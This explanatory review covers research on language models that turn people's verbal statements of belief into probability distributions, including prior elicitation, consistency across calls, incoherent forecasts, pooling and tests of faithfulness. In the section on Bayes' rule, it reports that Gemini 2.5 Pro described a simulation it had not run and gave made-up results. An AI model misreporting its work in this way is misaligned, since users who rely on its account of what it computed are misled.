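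The priors improved predictions for the new population on four of the five datasets. On the fifth, which had about 27,000 training examples, the prior had almost no influence. The largest average reduction in squared error was 7.9%, on housing data from Boston.

On three of the four datasets, however, the priors helped just as much with new cases from the original population, so they were making up for a small sample rather than for the change of population. Only the cancer data, with 1,106 training counties, showed a benefit specific to the change. In the main comparison, the error fell by 3.9% outside the South and by 0.1% within it.

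The spreads had mixed effects. On the Boston data, the centres helped only when the researchers also used the spreads. For four of the 11 weights, Opus had given the same number 50 times, so the prior effectively fixed those weights. On the cancer data, the priors reduced the error by 2.4% when every weight had the same spread and by only about 1% when the spreads came from the models.

Langseth and colleagues tested whether the content of the priors mattered by moving the numbers to the wrong measurements or flipping their signs at random. The original priors did significantly better than the altered ones in 20 of 24 comparisons. But the researchers had included their own hints about the direction of the most important effects in the prompts, so some of the useful knowledge may have come from them rather than the model.

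The results also depended heavily on the model and type of prior. Among 48 combinations on the Boston data, the worst was 2.3% less accurate than a prior centred on zero and the best was 11.2% more accurate, so testing only one could have made the method look helpful, useless or harmful. Using held-back training data to choose a combination gave an improvement of only 2.7%.

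## Does the same description give the same distribution twice?

Anyone can check a model's distribution by repeating the prompt, rewording it or trying another model. Repeated calls differ because the model generates words partly at random. Rewording can change the answer if the model is sensitive to wording that doesn't affect the meaning, and two models may differ because they learned different things in training.

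Most measurements of this variation come from questions about the world or about people's preferences, so the evidence about stated beliefs is mostly indirect. Huang mentions in a footnote that repeated calls gave "slightly different" replies with the same meaning, and in *LLM-BI* Gemini even changed the family of its prior for the slope between runs. He doesn't report how often this happens.

### Repeated calls

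In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much whole distributions vary. (Fan Huang, the first author, is not the Huang who ran the coin test.) In each prompt, they described a traveller and a departure airport, listed 300 American airports and asked for the probability of each destination. They sent each prompt up to 20 times, mainly to Llama-3.3-70B, at a low temperature to limit randomness.

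The most probable destinations stabilized after a few replies, but the less probable ones kept changing. The top five were the same in 36 of 74 pairs of replies. For flights from Indianapolis, the first reply gave some probability to 19 destinations, while 20 replies together named 32. With the much smaller Llama 8B, the figures were 29 and 100. Destinations outside the top five held 37% to 40% of the probability. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the 32 destinations only to 27.

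If the same is true of stated beliefs, a few model calls could establish the centre of a distribution but not its tails, and a clause such as "very unlikely to exceed 10" describes a tail.

Other tasks produce much less variation. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, September 2026), a study of share prices, found that 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's probabilities were identical in all five passes. Rounding also makes models repeat the same values. Zou and Liu found that 98% of the prior means they collected were multiples of 0.05, and that 306 replies contained only 28 different values.

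Distribird, software by Süli and colleagues, lets users suppress the remaining variation by lowering the temperature and fixing the seed, the number that starts the random choices. Repeated runs then converge on the same priors, which helps anyone who wants to check a published result. But a fixed seed repeats one draw, so the user doesn't see what other seeds would have produced.

### Paraphrases and different models

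Rewording a question can change a model's answer. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested 13 models on facts and mathematics. Overall accuracy changed only modestly between paraphrases, but models switched between right and wrong answers on up to 23% of questions, or slightly more.

Distributions seem to be less sensitive to changes in the prompt. When Huang and colleagues tried five wordings of the airport prompt, their summary measures had a standard deviation of about 10% of the mean. Shuffling the list of airports had a similar effect. Zou and Liu also tried five wordings, and on simulated Californian house prices the distance between the prior's centre and the true weights ranged only from 1.10 to 1.29.

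Changing the model made a bigger difference in the airport study. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between pairs of distributions, which is zero if they are identical and larger the more they differ.

| What changed | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Summer or winter | 0.10 |
| With or without a description of the traveller | 0.13 |
| The traveller's education | 0.26 |
| Regional airport or hub | 0.31 |
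| The traveller's age | 0.33 |
| Llama 70B or 405B | 0.36 |
| Llama 70B or 8B | 0.47 |
| Llama 405B or 8B | 0.50 |

The first five rows change the content of the prompt, so a good model's answers should change too. The last three rows compare different models on the same question. Llama 70B and 405B agreed on the most probable destination for only 30% of the 20 travellers. Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters more than the prompt. Their results support this well only for comparisons with the 8B model, because the margins of error for 0.33 and 0.36 overlap. They tested nine open models but did not compare any of them with real travellers, so the study measures repeatability, not faithfulness or accuracy.

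Zou and Liu found almost the opposite. On the simulated house prices, the prior means from Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a correlation of 0.985, about the same as two draws from a single model. The difference is probably due to the tasks, since there is a lot of text about what makes houses expensive but little that indicates where a traveller from Indianapolis wants to go. A stated belief could resemble either case. Two models will probably interpret "centred around 55 minutes" similarly, but may well interpret "moderate variability" differently.

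### Probabilities that permit a sure loss

A model's answers to related questions can also contradict each other. For example, it might give outcome A a probability of 60% and outcome B a probability of 50% when exactly one of them must happen. Someone who treated each probability as the fair price of a ticket that pays $1 if the outcome occurs would pay $1.10 for both tickets and get back $1 whatever happened. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. Probabilities are coherent if they don't allow a Dutch book, which is the case exactly when a single probability distribution could produce all of them.

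Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, looked for sure losses in the forecasts of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and the older Qwen 2.5 32B. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, Gemini gave a 35% probability that China would blockade or quarantine Taiwan by September 2026 and an 88% probability that it would not. It gave an 80% probability that Nvidia's share price would close below $150 at some point in 2026 and a 90% probability that it would close below $140, though any price below $140 is also below $150. It gave a conflict between India and Pakistan a 3% chance of causing "at least 1,000 deaths" and a 10% chance of causing a death toll in "four figures".

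The researchers tested 30 groups of related questions, ten for each of these three kinds of contradiction. When they asked the questions in separate conversations, almost every model gave contradictory answers in more than half of the groups of each kind. When they asked the questions in one conversation, Gemini's rate of contradiction fell to 10%, and Gemma gave contradictory answers in only one group.

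These rates count a discrepancy of one percentage point the same as one of 23. A few of the supposedly equivalent questions also differ slightly in meaning, since a court can "block" a rule temporarily without "striking it down".

Andrews and Sarkar instead measure the size of the contradiction, as the largest profit a bettor could guarantee for each dollar of tickets. In the example above, the bettor would sell half of each ticket for $0.55 in total and pay out $0.50, a profit of 5 cents. The same number gives the smallest correction that would make the probabilities coherent, which here means moving each by 5 points, to 55% and 45%.

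In one test, 15 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, answered 14 questions about the next day's return on a share. A bettor could make a guaranteed profit from inconsistencies in a model's answers, ranging from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. More coherent models also tended to be more accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) had found the same link earlier. But coherence does not guarantee accuracy, since a forecaster who is certain that every share will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly coherent.

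GPT-OSS-120B's contradictions almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked it all 14 questions in one prompt. Most of the irrelevant remarks they tried, including "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way," made the contradictions worse.

Differences between calls matter for any program that builds a distribution from separate answers. If one call returns an 8% probability of a value above 5 and another returns a 10% probability of a value above 10, no distribution can match both. Asking for all the probabilities in one prompt should help. Asking for the parameters of a Beta distribution removes the problem, because probabilities calculated from a single curve are consistent with each other.

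Beliefs before and after new evidence should also be related by Bayes' rule. Filbry and colleagues gave models a prior over some invented proteins and the exact rules that linked each protein to a measurement. In one example, Bayes' rule gave the leading protein a posterior probability of 97%. Gemma 4 31B answered 64% without reasoning and 97% with it. On a harder problem with no exact solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a simulation it had not run and reported made-up results. It came close to the right answer once it could run Python.

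### Two ways to pool distributions

A user with several distributions for one quantity, whether from several people or several calls, may want to combine them. The linear pool is a mixture, like the one in AutoElicit:

p(z) = w₁p₁(z) + … + w_N p_N(z).

The logarithmic pool multiplies the densities instead:

p(z) ∝ p₁(z)^(w₁) × … × p_N(z)^(w_N).

In both, the weights are non-negative and normally add up to 1. The sign ∝ means the result still has to be rescaled to a total probability of 1.

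Huang's reason for preferring the logarithmic pool, that a group can pool before or after updating, follows from its formula. If everyone sees the same data x with likelihood L(x | z), pooling the updated beliefs gives

[L p₁]^(w₁) × … × [L p_N]^(w_N) = L^(w₁ + … + w_N) × p₁^(w₁) × … × p_N^(w_N).

The weights add up to 1, so L appears once, just as it would if the group had pooled first. The linear pool lacks this property. Suppose two people hold Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 2), their weights are equal, and a coin lands heads 8 times in 10. If the group pools first, the data raise the weight on the component that started as Beta(8, 2) from 50% to 98%. If each person updates first and the group then pools with equal weights, that component's weight stays at 50%.

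For Beta distributions, the logarithmic pool averages the parameters. Huang tested it on two vague beliefs about a coin. The first speaker's "weak suspicion" of a bias towards heads had become Beta(1.6, 1.4). The second speaker recalled "a small tendency to land on tails" with low confidence, which Gemini turned into Beta(1.5, 2.0). Pooling the two with equal weights gives a = (1.6 + 1.5)/2 = 1.55 and b = (1.4 + 2.0)/2 = 1.70.

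Huang writes that the result is slightly broader than both original priors, and that this correctly reflects the conflict between them. The variance of Beta(a, b) is ab / [(a+b)²(a+b+1)], which gives:

| Distribution | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| First speaker, Beta(1.6, 1.4) | 0.533 | 0.0622 |
| Second speaker, Beta(1.5, 2.0) | 0.429 | 0.0544 |
| Logarithmic pool, Beta(1.55, 1.70) | 0.477 | 0.0587 |
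| Linear pool | 0.481 | 0.0611 |

The pooled variance lies between the other two, so the claim is wrong. The linear pool isn't broader than both either, because the two means are too close for their disagreement to add much variance. A logarithmic pool can be broader than its inputs when they conflict strongly. For example, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 2) each have a variance of 0.015, and their logarithmic pool, Beta(5, 5), has a variance of 0.023. But when the inputs are normal curves of equal width, the logarithmic pool has the same width no matter how far apart they are.

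### Why averaging many replies disappoints

Averaging works when errors are independent, because those that are too high cancel those that are too low. Zou and Liu tested whether language models' errors are independent by comparing the errors in different sets of prior means. The errors had correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 across draws, including draws from different vendors' models, and 0.92 to 0.99 across paraphrases. Adding small random amounts to the rounded numbers barely changed the correlations, so rounding didn't cause them.

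A standard formula shows how little such replies add. If K estimates are equally good and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, their average is worth

K / [1 + (K − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) discusses this limit for numerical estimates. With K = 20 and ρ = 0.95, the result is 1.05, so 19 further replies are worth about a twentieth of one independent opinion. Zou and Liu's correlations compare patterns of error across many weights, so the formula fits them only roughly, but their direct test agrees with it. On the diabetes data, the distance from the prior's centre to the true weights was 0.72 with one draw from Gemini and 0.72 with the average of 20. Averaging 60 replies to 20 paraphrases, much as AutoElicit does, didn't help either.

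Averaging such replies does little harm in itself. The danger comes from treating them as independent evidence. Zou and Liu prove this for a version of the logarithmic pool that gives each density a weight of 1 instead of 1/K. Suppose each draw's mean is

mₖ = β + b + eₖ,

where β is the true value, b is a bias that all the draws share and eₖ is a random error specific to that draw. Each draw also comes with a standard deviation s. Multiplying K normal densities adds their precisions, so the pooled precision is K/s² and the pooled standard deviation is s/√K. The random errors average out, but the pooled mean approaches β + b, because every draw contains the same b.

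With 20 draws and s = 0.5, the pooled standard deviation is 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.11. If the shared bias is also 0.5, a single draw with no other error is centred one standard deviation from the true value, which is unremarkable. After pooling, the true value is about 4.5 standard deviations from the centre, and the pooled curve gives values at least that far away a probability of only about 8 in a million. With more draws, the chance that an interval from the pool contains the true value falls towards zero.

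If b were zero and the errors were independent, multiplying the densities would be correct, as it is for 20 separate measurements. Zou and Liu's real draws did not meet these conditions. On the diabetes data, nominal 90% intervals contained 76% of the true weights with one draw and 10% with 20. On the simulated house prices, coverage fell from 42% to zero.

Huang's pool avoids this error because its weights add to 1. Twenty identical curves, each weighted 1/20, combine into the same curve, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Zou and Liu recommend moment matching, which uses a normal curve with the mean and variance of the linear pool. If the 20 means had a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of this normal curve would be √(0.5² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.51. That is slightly wider than the curve from one draw, as it should be, but moment matching doesn't correct the bias.

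Most of these results come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model, and Zou and Liu collected only three draws per task from Opus. Studies of forecasting have similar findings, though. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in earlier research. Some of this correlation would arise even among ideal forecasters, because an event that surprises one tends to surprise the others. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

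Combining forecasts from different models improves accuracy more than calling one model repeatedly. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best way to use five forecasts per question was to split them between Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a model trained for forecasting. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), weaker models can contribute a good deal if they differ enough from the rest. These studies measure forecast accuracy, so they don't show that a mixture of models would interpret a speaker's words better.

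### When the replies agree and the speaker doesn't

A shared bias can affect translation too. If a model consistently reads "quite confident" as weaker than the speaker meant, the draws will agree but all contain the same error. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) similarly warns that when models are used to label data, a perfectly stable measure can still be systematically biased.

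Differences between calls can be reasonable when the description is vague. "Very unlikely to exceed 10" allows several spreads, so a model that returns a different one on each call may be giving several fair readings of the phrase. If it always returned the same spread, its answers wouldn't show that the phrase is vague.

Suppose the speaker who was "quite confident" that a coin was fair meant a 90% chance that its bias lay between 0.4 and 0.6. Suppose also that 19 of 20 calls return Beta(5, 5), which puts a 47% probability on that range, and one returns Beta(20, 20), which puts about 80% on it. A user looking for agreement would discard the Beta(20, 20), although it is much closer to what the speaker meant. A linear pool of all 20 replies would put 48% on the range.

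## How can faithfulness be tested and improved?

A test of faithfulness needs a record of what the speaker meant, which repeated model calls can't supply. The record can be the speaker's text, a distribution that researchers chose in advance, the speaker's corrections, or the result of a human facilitator's interview with the speaker. Anyone can check a distribution against the text, but a search of recent preprints found no study that used any of the other three records to test a language model on people's own words, although one may exist elsewhere.

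### Checking a distribution against the text

Setting a range of acceptable probabilities for each clause turns the clause-by-clause check of Huang's statements into a repeatable test. For the slope, the test might require a probability below 5% for negative values and between 1% and 20% for values above 10. Gemini's Normal(2, 1) meets the first condition but fails the second. A program can check every reply this way without involving the speaker.

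This test is better at catching bad distributions than at confirming good ones. Log-normal curves with 97.5% quantiles of 9 and 25 both pass, because "very unlikely" allows either. A curve with a second peak at 6 could pass too, though nothing in the statement suggests one. Surveys of people are a safer source for the acceptable ranges than the model that returned the distribution, because that model may repeat its own misreading.

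### Describing a known distribution

Researchers could instead start with a known distribution. They would show it to people, perhaps as a histogram, and ask them to describe it in words. A model would turn each description back into a distribution, which the researchers would compare with the original. This would measure the error across the whole curve, including parts that the description barely mentions.

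Some of the error would come from people's descriptions rather than the model. If someone describes a 5% chance as "very unlikely", a reader can't tell from the phrase whether they meant 5% or 10%. A second group should therefore translate the same descriptions into probability distributions. If the model's errors are no larger than theirs, the wording is probably the main limit on accuracy. Even then, people may describe a graph differently from how they would describe their own beliefs.

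In the closest published experiment, Petridis and colleagues had models turn numbers into phrases and then back into numbers, but no people took part. The researchers could still sometimes tell which step caused the errors. GPT-5.4-nano chose phrases about as consistently as most models, so they attributed its large errors to the step where it turned those phrases back into numbers.

### Two measures of distance

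When the intended distribution is known, a formula can measure how far the returned one is from it. For normal distributions with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, the Wasserstein distance (of order 2) is

W = √[(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²].

This is the typical gap between matching quantiles, calculated as a root mean square, and it has the same units as the quantity itself.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence from the first distribution to the second is

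D = ln(σ₂/σ₁) + [σ₁² + (μ₁ − μ₂)²]/(2σ₂²) − ½.

D is the logarithm of the ratio of the first density to the second, averaged over many values drawn from the first distribution. It has no units, and it usually changes if the two distributions swap places.

Suppose a speaker's belief about the slope is Normal(2, 2), with a standard deviation of 2, and the model returns Normal(2, 1). The Wasserstein distance is √(0² + 1²) = 1. The divergences are

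intended to returned: ln(1/2) + 4/2 − 1/2 = 0.81

returned to intended: ln(2/1) + 1/8 − 1/2 = 0.32.

The divergence from intended to returned is larger because the speaker considers many values plausible that have almost no probability under the returned curve. This direction is therefore more useful for catching overconfident translations. The returned 95% interval, from 0.04 to 3.96, contains only 67% of the speaker's intended probability.

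The table compares this error with two others that have the same Wasserstein distance.

| Returned distribution | Wasserstein distance | Divergence, intended to returned | Divergence, returned to intended | Intended belief inside the returned 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal(2, 1), too narrow | 1 | 0.81 | 0.32 | 67% |
| Normal(2, 3), too wide | 1 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 99.7% |
| Normal(3, 2), centre too high | 1 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 92% |

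Each measure has a weakness. The Wasserstein distance depends on the units, so researchers have to rescale slopes, prices and temperatures before averaging distances across them. The divergence from the intended distribution to the returned one is infinite if the returned distribution gives zero probability to anything the speaker thinks possible. For example, if Huang's speaker meant Normal(0, 12.5) for the intercept, the divergence to Gemini's Uniform(−25, 25) is infinite, even though about 95% of the speaker's probability lies within those limits.

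### Showing the result to the speaker

Speakers can object to a distribution even if they had none in mind. A program could show Huang's speaker that Normal(2, 1) has quartiles of 1.3 and 2.7 and gives a 5% chance of a slope above 3.6, then record any corrections. SHELF facilitators already give this kind of feedback. Such feedback can expose errors that no check of the text would find, such as the wrong spread for "moderate variability".

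Speakers may accept whatever distribution they see, because the model's numbers can anchor their judgment and someone with a vague belief may find many curves reasonable. To measure this, researchers could show some speakers the model's quantiles and others a version twice as wide. If both groups accept what they see equally often, their acceptance is poor evidence of faithfulness.

*PriorWeaver* (2025) describes a similar test of a tool in which people express their knowledge by building a dataset. Participants in its user study rated, from 1 to 5, how accurately the tool had translated their knowledge into priors and how well the final priors matched what they knew. Researchers could ask the same questions about a language model's translation. Recording people's corrections would be more informative, because a rating of 4 doesn't show whether the spread was slightly wrong or off by a factor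 of two.

Quantiles may also confuse people who have never used them. *A Least-Squares Approach to Sample-Based Prior Elicitation* (2026) describes earlier work in which researchers inferred a prior from experts' choices between graphs of hypothetical future data. A program could show the speaker similar graphs drawn from the model's distribution.

### Comparing with a human facilitator

An expert could also write a statement for the model and then go through a full interview with a facilitator. The comparison is fair only if the expert's belief stays the same between the two. A SHELF workshop includes training and a review of the evidence, which may change what the expert thinks, so the expert should write the statement after these steps. Researchers should also vary which method comes first, since experts may remember their earlier answers.

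The facilitator's result isn't a perfect standard either. A second facilitator might obtain a different distribution from the same expert, and the model can't reasonably be expected to match both. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, warns that groups of human experts also diverge on AI risks, so even the human baseline is uncertain. Some participants worried about replacing experts with language models, but there was strong interest in testing the idea.

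Comparisons between models and experts, such as the one by Selby and colleagues, mostly leave out the expert's statement. In *Scalable Delphi* (2026), language models play both the experts and the mediator, and in one experiment they give 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This could produce useful forecasts, but there is no human belief to compare the quantiles with.

### Tests of the model's own belief

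Other studies test whether a model's stated probabilities match the rest of its behaviour. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (February 2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout details about patients and asked each model for the probability of a disease. In a separate conversation, they asked the same model to diagnose the disease, rule it out or defer.

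If the stated probability contains everything the model has inferred about the disease, the model's choices shouldn't help predict which patients are ill among those given the same probability. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% probability and diagnoses the disease in 40 of them. If 45% of those 40 are ill but only 20% of the other 60 are, the diagnoses contain information that the stated probability leaves out.

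The researchers tested 16 combinations of model and diagnosis task, counting GPT-5's two reasoning levels as separate models. All 16 failed the test, though the gaps were often small. Adding the choice to the stated probability reduced the error in predicting illness by an average of 5% to 6% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, and 15% for Llama. The researchers also checked whether choices shifted consistently as the stated probability rose. Nine combinations clearly passed, one clearly failed and the rest were borderline.

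In September, Smolin and Wilder (2026) followed this up in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, which tested nine models, including two versions of GPT-5.6. They asked 16 related questions about each case, such as whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease. They inferred one underlying degree of belief from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from many answers. Weaker models were more sensitive to framing, and often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described differently.

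Capstick and colleagues made a similar comparison in AutoElicit. They asked GPT-3.5-turbo to predict outcomes for made-up cases as though it were using a linear formula, then worked out the weights from its predictions. They compared these "in-context" priors with the priors the model had stated, using an energy statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and can reach 1. The statistic ranged from 0.15 to 0.39 on five medical datasets. The in-context priors were often centred near zero, so they suspect that the model failed to use its knowledge when predicting. They acknowledge that the stated priors could be the unreliable ones instead.

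"Faithful" can also describe how a model expresses its own uncertainty. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) call hedges faithful if they match how often the model's repeated answers agree. Their training raised OLMo2 13B's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, where 0.5 means the hedges are unrelated to the agreement and 1 means they match it perfectly.

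All four studies concern the model's belief rather than the speaker's, so a model could do well in all of them and still translate a speaker's "very unlikely" as less than one in a quadrillion. Researchers could adapt the decision-based test by having the speaker make the choices. For example, the speaker might choose between winning a prize if the slope exceeds 5 and winning the same prize if a spinner lands on a section covering 5% of its face. A speaker who prefers to bet on the slope thinks it has more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5. Normal(2, 1) gives that only a 0.13% chance, so it can't represent the speaker's belief.

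### Leaving the arithmetic to a program

Some of the errors in Huang's examples would disappear if the prompt asked the model for quantiles instead of parameters. For the slope, the model might return a median of 1.75 and a 95% quantile of 10, and a program would calculate that a log-normal needs a σ of 1.06. The speaker can judge a 5% chance of exceeding 10 more easily than that σ, and can change it. The model also wouldn't have to do the probability calculations that Paruchuri and colleagues found models poor at. In *OpenEstimate*, however, asking for quantiles made little difference to accuracy. The models in that study had no statement to translate, so quantiles might still improve faithfulness.

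The case for offering more distribution families is firmer, because the improvement follows from the formulas, as in the Gamma(3, 1) example for the slope. Models have trouble with skewed families, but this matters less if a program fits the curve. The speaker should still see the fitted distribution, because any family adds details that nobody stated.

### Asking the speaker a question

A clarifying question is most useful when the possible answers lead to very different distributions. Suppose someone says a slope is "very unlikely" to exceed 10, and a program models the slope as log-normal, with the person's best guess as the median. If "very unlikely" means 5%, changing the median from 1.5 to 2 moves the 97.5% quantile only from 14.4 to 13.6. If the median is 1.75, changing the meaning of "very unlikely" from 2% to 10% moves that quantile from 9 to 25. The program could make this comparison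 first, then ask about the chance of exceeding 10 rather than the best guess.

Language models can conduct this sort of conversation. In *Modular AI agents for transportation surveys and interviews*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an interviewer that asked people, including transport professionals, to clarify their answers during the interview. They report better responses and higher completion rates, but their interviewer collected opinions rather than probability distributions.

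The questions used to elicit beliefs can have gaps. *LLM Enhancement with Domain Expert Mental Model to Reduce LLM Hallucination* (2025) found that questions written by a language model and by people were broadly comparable, but one of the model's questions, about potential partners, missed a crucial dimension that an expert would have included. The interviews produced yes-or-no classifications rather than probability distributions, but a similar omission when eliciting a distribution could leave out a whole source of uncertainty.

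*InfoGatherer* (2026) measures the accuracy of the conclusions a system reaches after asking follow-up questions. Its method did better than one based on ordinary probabilities. The paper argues that forcing incomplete evidence into a single distribution can create "artificial certainty". It also criticises an earlier system that stops asking when the model's own answers agree, because that agreement can grow without new information. For elicitation, it would be better to stop when the speaker accepts the quantiles or can't answer more precisely.

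### A scale for one speaker

A program could learn what a particular speaker's phrases mean instead of asking about each one. This works only if each person uses phrases consistently. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, several reviews suggest that individuals are consistent, even though they differ greatly from one another. Other studies cast doubt on this, partly because context changes how people read a phrase.

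The idea predates language models. Wallsten, Budescu and Zwick (1993) had each analyst choose a small personal vocabulary and assign meanings to the phrases, then compared this method with giving numbers directly. Karelitz and Budescu (2004), in *You Say "Probable" and I Say "Likely"*, studied ways to convert one person's phrases into another's.

A few human judgments might be enough to convert hedges into probabilities. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) first ranked the hedges that appear in reports. Two radiologists then gave probabilities for two phrases, "less likely" and "most likely", in ten example sentences each. The researchers used these probabilities to anchor an S-shaped curve that converts every other phrase's rank score into a probability.

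A similar curve could adjust population averages to one speaker. Suppose the speaker's log odds for each phrase are a straight-line function of the average person's:

speaker's log odds = c + d × average log odds.

Two phrases determine c and d. On average, people take "unlikely" to mean 20% and "likely" to mean 66%. If this speaker means 10% and 75%, then c is 0.03 and d is 1.61. The average for "very unlikely" is 12%, which becomes 4% for this speaker. With a median slope of 1.75, the 97.5% quantile falls from 32 to 12. The straight line is an assumption, so it makes sense to check it with a third phrase.

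Assigning a single number to each phrase hides how vague the phrase is, so *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (2024) represents phrases as distributions over probabilities. The distributions for "maybe" and "exactly equal probability" might both centre on 50%, but the one for "maybe" would be much wider. A program could use the width of each distribution to decide which phrases to ask about.

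### Learning the scale and the model together

A program can also learn what phrases mean from how someone uses them. *IDEA* (He, Jiang and colleagues, April 2026) does this with a language model's own phrases. For a decision such as whether to approve a loan, the model lists yes-or-no factors, like whether the applicant has a good credit history. The researchers then describe up to 256 combinations of these factors. For each one, the model rates how likely approval is, using one of seven phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely".

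IDEA fits a logistic regression, a formula that turns the factors into a probability. Fitting it requires a number for each phrase the model uses, such as "likely". These numbers are unknown, but they could be estimated if the regression were already fitted. IDEA therefore starts with values from the psychological literature, then alternates between fitting the regression and updating the values.

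In the first step, it estimates the probability behind each answer as a weighted average:

estimate = [τ₁ × regression's prediction + τ₂ × phrase's current value]/(τ₁ + τ₂).

The weights τ₁ and τ₂ reflect how precise each source is. In the second step, IDEA refits the regression to these estimates and moves each phrase's value towards the estimates for the answers that used it, while keeping the seven phrases in order. It repeats both steps until the fit barely improves.

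Suppose "likely" starts at 0.70, and the model used it for three combinations for which the regression predicts 0.80, 0.84 and 0.88. Averaging 0.70 with each prediction, with equal weights, gives estimates of 0.75, 0.77 and 0.79, so the value of "likely" rises to their average, 0.77. Refitting the regression then changes its predictions slightly, and the process repeats.

With Qwen-3-32B, IDEA averaged 78.6% accuracy over five datasets. With the fixed phrase values from the literature, accuracy fell to 71.8%, below the 73.2% from asking the model directly for a probability. About half of the drop came from one dataset on share prices. With two smaller Qwen models, fixed values lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points.

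These results measure accuracy, and the phrases were the model's own. The alternating steps use only the model's answers, so they make its phrases consistent with a simple formula but don't check what any person means by them. The same method could in principle learn a speaker's scale if the speaker rated many combinations in their own words, but this would take far more effort than giving numbers for two or three phrases.

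IDEA also lets experts edit the regression directly, for example by removing a factor's influence. In a user study, these edits corrected 38% of the system's errors, compared with 12% when experts gave equivalent feedback in words to a model that reasoned step by step. The errors were wrong decisions rather than misread beliefs, but the result suggests that speakers should be able to correct a wrong quantile directly instead of explaining the problem to the model.
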